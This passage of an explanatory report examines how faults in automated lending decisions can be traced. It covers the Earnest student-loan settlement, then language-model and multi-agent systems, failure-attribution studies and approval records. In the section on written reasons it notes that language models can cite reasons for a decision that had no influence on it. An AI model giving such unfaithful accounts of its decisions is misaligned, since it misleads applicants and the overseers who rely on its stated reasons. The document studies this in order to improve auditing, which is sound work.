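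Whether the rule was wrong is more contentious. The Attorney General alleged that it created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin, in breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In January 2026, however, the Department of Justice and the CFPB withdrew a 2023 statement that had warned lenders about such policies, and they now hold that lenders may legitimately consider immigration status in several circumstances. The rule caused the refusals whether or not it was lawful.

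### The school default rate

Earnest's refinancing model was at first a scorecard, although the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) presents the case as one about artificial intelligence. People chose the scorecard's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. Until September 13, 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. Each applicant's subscore for this variable counted towards their total. The Attorney General alleges that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised.

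People selected the variable, so an investigator can trace its effect to a design decision. The investigator can also fairly easily rerun individual refusals with a neutral subscore for the school if Earnest kept the subscores and the pass mark, but the assurance does not establish whether it did.

It is less clear whether the fault was the variable or the lack of testing. Metrey thinks the Attorney General objected to Earnest's failure to test the variable's effects, not to its use of public data. But in the assurance, the Attorney General alleges that every use of the variable broke the law, and separately that Earnest failed to test its models. The variable caused the unequal effect, though testing might have revealed it.

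The legal standard for this allegation has also changed. The allegation rests on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* now takes the position that the Act does not recognise such liability, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree. The Attorney General also alleged that using the variable was unfair and deceptive under Massachusetts law.

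### Overrides without a policy or a record

Earnest had no written policy on how underwriters should make exceptions to the model's recommendations, and no practice for recording those exceptions. It had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them. Underwriters relied partly on the theory that certain degrees and careers lead to high incomes. For example, they could offer someone at a top law firm a better rate than the one based on the model's score. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

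An investigator could establish from this that Earnest did not follow its policy on who had to approve exceptions. The Attorney General also alleges that some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* recommends that lenders look for pairs of applicants like these. Such a pair shows that the decisions were inconsistent but not which one was wrong, and a list of factors without weights could probably justify either. An audit of refusals would also miss price overrides, because those applicants still got loans.

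An unrecorded override can also lead an investigator to the wrong cause. Both the scorecard and the underwriters considered education, so they could penalise the same applicant for similar reasons. In a hypothetical case, an applicant needs 600 points and would have 605 without any penalty. The scorecard deducts 10 points for her college's default rate, and an underwriter deducts another 10 because he doubts that her degree will lead to a well-paid job.

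| Penalty removed | Final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 585 | Refuse |
| School default rate | 595 | Refuse |
| Underwriter's deduction | 595 | Refuse |
| Both | 605 | Approve |

Suppose the file contains the applicant's data and the refusal, but not the underwriter's deduction. An investigator who reruns the scorecard gets 595, which is low enough for a refusal, so the file seems complete. The investigator then removes the school default rate, gets 605, and wrongly concludes that this variable alone caused the refusal. Because of the underwriter's deduction, the applicant would have been refused even without that variable.

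### A model that copied earlier decisions

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its decisions on refinancing applicants. The invented lender's model similarly learned an old income rule from past refusals. The assurance gives no reason for Earnest's design, but a lender has no repayment history for a new product, so copying decisions from an existing one may have seemed a practical way to start.

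Earnest launched the new loans in 2019, after it had dropped the school default rate from its refinancing model and ended its underwriters' discretion. If the model for the new loans copied decisions from before those changes, it could have preserved the effects of both the default rate and the discretion. A student refused in 2021 might then have been refused partly because of adjustments that underwriters made for other people in 2016. The assurance does not specify which years' decisions Earnest used.

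Design documents could prove that Earnest meant to copy earlier decisions, but not how many of the new model's refusals came from the school variable and how many from the underwriters. An investigator could estimate the underwriters' share by retraining the model without the decisions they had changed, but Earnest had no practice of recording which decisions those were.

The two products also served different people. In the interview *Susan Ehrlich of Earnest* (Renton, 2019), the company's chief executive confirmed that the new loans were for current students, not graduates. An underwriter assessing a refinancing application could consider the applicant's job at a law firm, while a first-year student may not yet have chosen a career. A sound decision about the refinancing applicant could therefore be a poor guide to assessing the student.

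### False reasons for refusal

When employees refused an application manually, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached its result.

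An investigator could compare the menu with the models' inputs and prove, without opening any applicant's file, that employees had no way to give certain true reasons. But the same finding makes the reasons in those files poor evidence of what caused each refusal. Suppose 300 applicants are refused, 100 each because of income, debt and school rank. If the menu lacks school rank and employees divide the school-rank cases equally between the other two reasons, the files will show 150 refusals for income, 150 for debt and none for school rank.

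A lender can correctly refuse an applicant who is a poor risk and still breach Regulation B by giving inaccurate reasons in the notice, because the regulation requires the reasons to reflect what the lender actually considered.

### Separate duties for each component

Earnest agreed to different duties for its models, knock-out rules, human underwriting and refusal notices:

| Component | Person or group responsible | What Earnest must keep or provide |
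|---|---|---|
| Models | Oversight team with a chairperson | Training algorithms and data, parameters, dates of use and test results |
| Knock-out rules | A designated steward | Factors, thresholds, dates of use and test results |
| Human underwriting | No separate owner specified | Documentation of every decision |
| Refusal notices | No separate owner specified | Methods for checking each reason on every notice |

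Every year, Earnest must test both its models and its knock-out rules for fair lending, and review human underwriting if it still uses it. It must also control overrides of scores and prices. The assurance defines human underwriting as using discretion to assess creditworthiness. This excludes staff who only verify incomes or documents, although they could also be called reviewers.

For each application, Earnest must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the decision and any price offered. If the applicant accepts a loan, Earnest must also keep the repayment history. Recording how the prediction was used should help an investigator tell whether a refusal followed the model or came from an underwriter. But a full override record would also need the reviewer's identity and the evidence, which these requirements do not specify.

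Earnest has to keep the documentation of its decisions for only four years after acting on an application. The chief executive told Renton that refinancing customers might have an 11-year loan, so four years could be too short for them.

The assurance also bans the disputed practices, but some of the bans are harder to audit than others. Earnest may not use school rank or the Cohort Default Rate as an input to any model, which an auditor can check by reading the list of inputs. The ban does not cover degree type, and other variables could still carry some of the same information. For immigration status, Earnest must end the knock-out rule and ensure that no underwriting model replicates it. An auditor can check the second requirement only by testing how the models behave.

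Even then, it may be hard to decide what counts as replicating the rule. The banned rule refused all non-citizens without a green card before they reached full underwriting. A model that assessed these applicants and then refused 95% of them might not fall under the ban's literal wording. Some of those refused might be poor risks, so the auditor would have to compare them with other applicants in similar financial circumstances.

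### No error rates by component

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office gives no error rates for the rules, models or underwriters, and doesn't say how many people each affected. Readers therefore can't tell which component did the most harm, or how often two of them contributed to the same refusal. The $2.5 million payment doesn't show this either, because the assurance doesn't divide it between the allegations.

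The Attorney General did not need this information to make her case. She alleged that the override practices were unfair or deceptive "independently or in combination", and alleged the same of the missing tests and safeguards. A regulator can object to a practice without showing which applicants it harmed. Earnest would need more detail to find those applicants and reconsider their cases.

The default figures published by Earnest's parent company can't supply the missing evidence. In a letter to senators, Sheldon (2025), Navient's general counsel, reported that about 0.59% of the $14.6 billion in refinancing loans made since 2020 had entered default by June 2025. Those loans were made after Earnest had stopped using the school default rate and ended the underwriters' discretion, and the figures exclude all the applicants Earnest refused.

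## Language models and agents that do several jobs at once

Earnest's knock-out rules, scorecard and underwriters were at least distinct, so the Attorney General could describe what each of them did. A lender could now give all of that work to one language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The lender would give the model a prompt containing its credit policy, the application form and the supporting documents, and ask for a decision with reasons.

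### One model in all three roles

To answer that prompt, the language model must act as a rule when it applies the minimum income, as a statistical model when it estimates whether the applicant will repay, and as a reviewer when it weighs whether an employer's letter justifies an exception. It then writes the refusal notice.

One component may decide several questions, so a model that answers them all at once still leaves each question with a single decider. But the system can't record one answer before the model starts on the next question, and an investigator can't judge each answer by its own standard. A lender with separate components can solve that problem by storing more data, but here there is only one output to store. The questions can also affect one another inside the model. A warm letter from an employer, which should matter only to whether the lender grants an exception, might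 change how the model interprets an unclear payslip.

Take an applicant who earns $1,300 every two weeks before tax, or $33,800 a year, and takes home $1,050 of each payment. The policy requires $30,000 before tax. The model refuses her, and the notice reads "Your income does not meet our minimum." At least three different faults could produce that sentence:

| What went wrong | Annual income used | What needs repair |
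|---|---|---|
| The model treated the payslip as monthly | $15,600 | Reading of documents |
| The model used take-home pay | $27,300 | Reading of the policy |
| Her job history led to the refusal, and the model gave income as the reason | None | Assessment of risk |

A notice that included the figure $15,600 would point to the first fault, but the model could have produced that figure after reaching a refusal. The figure is certain to affect the decision only if ordinary code compares it with the minimum, as in Antunes and colleagues' design for legal documents.

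### What written reasons can establish

Solozobov warns that language models can justify an output by citing constraints that had no influence on it, and proposes tying each stated reason to something software can verify, such as a logged check of a limit. Both the warning and the proposal rest on argument rather than measurement.

It is easier to measure whether the documents support what a model writes. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, studied a chatbot that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. It searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. In one test on 64 questions, a second language model judged what share of the claims in each answer the passages supported. The average was 72% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 61% for GPT-5.6. The judging model can also make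 mistakes, and results for technical answers may not carry over to loan decisions, but the figures are a reason to check a model's written justification against the file before relying on it.

A reason that the file supports may have played no part in the decision. An applicant's income may be low, but the model may have refused her for another reason. To find out, the lender has to rerun the case with a different income.

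Replay is harder with a language model because the same input can produce different outputs. Jiang and colleagues requested the setting that is supposed to minimise this variation, but the service they used didn't apply it. Two otherwise identical runs generated different search queries for all 78 questions tested, which changed the final diagnosis in 16% of cases. They solved the problem by storing the queries and reusing them. In other experiments, when they reran the unchanged chatbot, the result changed for roughly a quarter of its individual responses.

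The lender therefore needs many runs. Suppose it runs the original file 100 times and gets 70 refusals, then raises the income to $80,000 and gets 66 refusals in another 100 runs. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points, so a drop of four points is no evidence that income mattered, whatever the notice gives as the reason. A drop to 10 refusals would show that it did. It still wouldn't show whether the model had misread the payslip or the policy, because a much higher income would fix either problem.

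### When several agents share a task

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. Developers often have several agents work together. One of them, the orchestrator, splits up a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. At a lender, one agent might collect documents, another calculate income and a third draft the decision.

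This produces messages between agents that an investigator can read, which is an improvement on a single answer. Solozobov identifies three remaining obstacles:

- Decision diffusion: the result comes from many delegated decisions, so no single record contains "the decision".
- Evidence fragmentation: each agent has its own log, often without a shared case number, and the instructions that authorised a step may disappear once the task ends.
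- Responsibility ambiguity: the orchestrator has authority over the task but little information about how the other agents reached their results, while those agents lack the wider context.

Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits on its actions, the checks it made and its output, and link this record to that of the agent that delegated the task. A lender can't require this of an outside company whose model it rents. Solozobov expects attribution to be impossible without such linked records. That seems too strong where a system keeps one complete transcript, because people have traced failures from ordinary transcripts.

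Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, did this on a large scale. They collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The experts did not always agree. In this dataset, called Who&When, an error at step t is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to the correction. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

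t* = min { t : correcting step t leads to success }

This is the "but for" test with a rule for choosing among several causes. It shares that test's difficulty with overdetermination. If two agents make unrelated errors and either error alone would ruin the answer, there may be no step that qualifies.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the experts' labels. The most accurate method for naming the agent gave the model the whole log at once and was right in 53.5% of cases. The most accurate method for naming the step took the model through the log one step at a time and was right in 14.2%. (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* attributes both figures to a single best method, but they belong to two different ones.)

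Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent usually acts more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. If the responsible agent took eight of the steps in a log, someone who knew only its name and guessed among those steps would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the right one. An engineer who has to repair a particular instruction needs to know which step was responsible.

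### Later results on finding the decisive step

Accuracy has improved since, but not enough to rely on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that later in 2025, Ma and colleagues correctly identified the step responsible for a failure 36.2% of the time in the same family of tests, using a method that looks for causal structure in the log. An engineer who relied on it would repair the wrong step almost two times in three.

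Newer language models alone have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) used the original step-by-step method with three models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. The models found the step that caused the failure in about 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. This range is only roughly comparable with the earlier 14.2%, because one of the datasets was not part of the 2025 study. Larger models might do better.

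Several methods published in October 2026 follow errors from one agent to the next. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, give an example in which one step ran code that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two American presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing the answer to its source would lead back to the code, which was right, rather than to the agent that misread its output.

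Their method looks for this kind of fault in three stages:

1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it depended on.
2. For the one or two likeliest sources of each step, the model classifies how the step used them. It may have used a source correctly, misread it, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one.
3. The model receives the full log together with these findings and names the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

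On 1,228 failed runs in five test sets, this method was the most accurate of eight, or tied for first, at identifying the step. It was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate than asking a single question about the whole log. Guo and colleagues also measured each stage's contribution in four of the test sets. Information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results by itself, but adding the findings about how each step used its sources improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

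*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy in its own comparison on both parts of Who&When. The two comparisons cover different methods and data, so they don't establish which method is better. In the second study, every method was still markedly worse at identifying the responsible step than the responsible agent.

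Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro, a later dataset, have more than one acceptable answer. It also counts how often a method's answer falls within one or three steps of the labelled step. A close answer can save an engineer time, but the neighbouring step may belong to a different agent with a different owner.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly concludes from the older figures that automated attribution can rank the steps worth examining, but that a person should decide the cause when the answer determines what to repair or whom to hold responsible. The newer figures don't overturn this conclusion. If the person can't tell from the log which of two explanations is correct, they should record the cause as unresolved and name the missing evidence.

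### Giving each failure an owner

Developers can make attribution easier by asking which component needs repair, instead of which of many steps went wrong. Jiang and colleagues do this for the Argonne chatbot. Their system examines each logged answer and assigns any failure to one of five causes, each with its own owner:

| Cause | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A tool or outside service failed | Platform team |
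| Prompt | The answer broke an explicit policy, for instance by describing the wrong computer | Prompt policy |
| Retrieval | The document collection had the information, but the search did not return it | Retrieval team |
| Knowledge | The collection lacked the information | Documentation team |
| Model | The passages were sufficient, but the answer was still wrong | Model team |

There are two other results. "No failure" requires positive evidence that the answer was sound, and "unknown" means that the evidence supports no attribution.

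An ordered list of 28 rules makes the first assignment, which is determined by the first rule that fits. The rules check for broken tools first, then policy breaches, then problems with the search, and finally the quality of the answer. The order matters because a search that returns the wrong passages will probably lead to a poor answer, and a system that scored the answer first would attribute the failure to the model. An investigator at a lender checks the inputs before the model for the same reason. The component that checks the search never receives the chatbot's answer, so a bad answer can't influence its assessment.

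A second agent then audits the assignment. It can search the document collection for evidence that the chatbot never had. It may change the assignment only if one of seven kinds of rule made it, all of which rely on evidence the agent can check itself. In other cases, the system records the agent's disagreement for a person to review. Human experts make the final decision on disputed or uncertain cases.

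Jiang and colleagues evaluated the system on 2,174 real answers before and after a round of improvements. The number of answers without an attribution fell from 900 (41.4%) to 309 (14.2%). Most of that drop came from repairing the search test, which had returned no verdict on 729 answers. The drop alone doesn't show that the attributions are right, because a system that assigned every failure at random would leave no cases unattributed.

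Comparison with experts is a better test. Three scientists labelled a separate sample and a fourth settled disagreements, which gave 150 answers with a reference label. The system matched the reference label on 108 answers before the improvements and 123 afterwards. On the 52 answers that nobody had used to design the improvements, it matched 35 before and 40 after. That gain of five is small, and about two thirds of the 150 answers had a label from only one expert. Edits meant to change nothing also altered 9 of 171 assignments in one trial and 11 in another.

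Repairs provide a further check, because fixing the right component should reduce the failure. The system had blamed the prompt for many unnecessary clarifying questions. Jiang and colleagues changed the prompt and ran 288 questions again, with a rerun of the old prompt for comparison:

| Language model | Clarifying questions, old prompt | Clarifying questions, new prompt | Needed questions not asked, old prompt | Needed questions not asked, new prompt |
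|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 128 | 101 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 68 | 37 | 17 | 24 |

The repair reduced the problem but led the chatbot to skip more questions it should have asked. The repair also changed answers it wasn't supposed to affect, so the experiment can't show that the new instruction itself made the difference.

A test of the "knowledge" cause gave clearer evidence. The system had found no documentation on certain AI coding tools, so staff wrote a page about them. When the researchers gave the chatbot that page directly, the share of relevant facts in its answers rose from 7% to 20%. With an unrelated page of the same length, the share was 6%. This supports the attribution, although the test bypassed the search that would normally have to find the page. No new page had reached the live system by the time of the study, and three of the five causes had not gone through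 a complete repair.

### Boundaries between components as categories

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies a similar idea to AI programs that write software. It lists 13 boundaries where a failure can begin:

- Before the work starts: accepting the wrong task, dividing it badly, or letting two agents change the same thing.
- During the work: poor reasoning from good evidence, out-of-date evidence, a faulty computing environment, or an outside action that happens twice or only partly.
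- During checking: a check that crashes, or one that runs properly but can't detect the defect.
- Afterwards: combining results wrongly, releasing a result that should have been stopped, breaking something during a restart, or leaving work waiting because capacity has run out.

In one example, a planning agent chooses an obsolete interface, a coding agent builds what the plan specifies, and a test shows that the parts don't fit together. The test only detected the failure and the coding agent followed the plan, so the failure probably began with the plan. But if the search tool had given the planning agent old documentation, the failure began with the search. The monograph recommends recording the whole chain, because a single label can't show it.

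A system of agents can fail even when no agent made a mistake. For example, two agents may start from the same version of a program and make changes that each work alone but conflict when combined. The fault then lies in the procedure for combining work, although a log sorted by time would make the agent that finished last look responsible. Attribution methods that can only identify an agent as the cause will get such failures wrong.

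The monograph does not test whether these 13 categories help engineers find causes faster. It cites a related scheme by Raj and colleagues, which sorts 41 kinds of failure by the interaction where the fault began and the component whose owner must repair it. The best of four automated judges agreed with people's labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score is corrected for chance. People and software can therefore apply such categories fairly consistently, but they can still agree on the wrong cause.

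### Recording who decided what

Many systems ask a person to approve an agent's proposal before it takes effect. An entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't record which version she approved or what she saw when she approved it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record that contains the proposal, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the reviewer's identity and decision, and the policy version. The record also shows when the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule instead of asking a person.

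Two optional logs are especially useful for attribution. One records why the system asked for human review, such as a failed check. The other records the difference between what the system proposed and what the person approved. If an agent drafts a loan refusal citing low income and a reviewer changes the reason to excessive debt, an investigator can tell who contributed which reason. The investigator may still not know why the reviewer made the change, because the first log only records why the system asked for review. To capture the reviewer's reasons, the lender would still need the ground and evidence fields of an override record.

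Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing such records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. Where a trace included the text or code under review, the reconstructed version always matched the original. A separate check for missing or unsuitable approval steps was right on all 999 workflow plans the researchers invented to test it.

The translation data shows how the records help to find a cause. The researchers simulated two ways of skipping human review and compared the results with what people had actually decided:

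| Simulated policy | Reviews skipped | Decisions that differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse earlier decisions on identical text | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Also skip short, supposedly low-risk translations | 25.0% | 10.6% |

The second policy skipped another 8.2% of reviews and added 5.2 percentage points of disagreement, so the person had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases. The records showed that this disagreement came from the rule for short translations. An investigator with only the final texts would have found it harder to separate the effects of that rule from those of reusing old decisions.

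Translators also edit for style, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. A keyword search could classify only 13.8% of the disagreements in skipped cases, mostly as smoother wording or a different order of phrases. The researchers did not compare their design with a working approval system, and the public traces contained no proof of the reviewers' authority.

### Does splitting the work make a capable model worse?

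A developer may reasonably object that these designs waste what a language model is good at. A model that reads the whole file might notice that a low income in March reflects parental leave, while a narrow step that only adds up payslips would miss it. Mistakes also accumulate across steps. If a decision needs four steps, each right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right in

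0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%

of cases. A single model with 90% accuracy would make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, while the four steps would produce a mistake somewhere in about 115.

Measured comparisons don't give a general answer, but their results are less discouraging than this calculation. In the most direct comparison, by Guo and colleagues, the same model did better with three stages than with one question. Each stage had the full log, so dividing the questions didn't remove any context. But more steps were not always better. On three test sets, checking only the 13–23% of hand-offs that seemed most relevant was at least as accurate as checking all of them.

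In Zhang and colleagues' study, reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, while going through the log step by step worked best for identifying the responsible step.

Jiang and colleagues compared rules, a freely deciding agent and a combination of the two on an earlier version of their expert-labelled sample:

| Who makes the assignment | Match with experts, 99 development cases | Match with experts, 45 held-out cases |
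|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 73% | 64% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 71% |
| Rules, with the agent allowed to change some results | 81% | 71% |

The objection has some support here, because the agent alone did better than the rules alone. But the combination, which limits what the agent may change, was as accurate as the agent. It wrongly gave missing documentation as the cause five times, while the agent alone did so once. Jiang and colleagues chose the combination because people can inspect the conditions under which the agent may intervene, not because they claim it is more accurate. Limiting the agent by its own stated confidence worked less well, with 67% on the held-out cases. There were only 45 of those cases, so a difference of seven percentage points is about three answers.

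All three comparisons concern finding faults in AI systems, so they are indirect evidence about loans or benefits. A lender could run its own test by putting the same files, with known correct answers, through a single prompt and a divided process. The divided process may be the better choice even if it makes somewhat more mistakes at first, because its records show where they occur. In the four-step example, raising one step's accuracy from 97% to 99.5% would reduce mistakes from about 115 to 92 in 1,000, fewer than the single model makes.

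The lender can also keep most of the context. The step that works out income should have every document that bears on income, including the letter about parental leave, but it doesn't need the applicant's address or character reference. A later step can receive the whole file and decide whether policy allows an exception, as long as it can't change the income figure without leaving a record.
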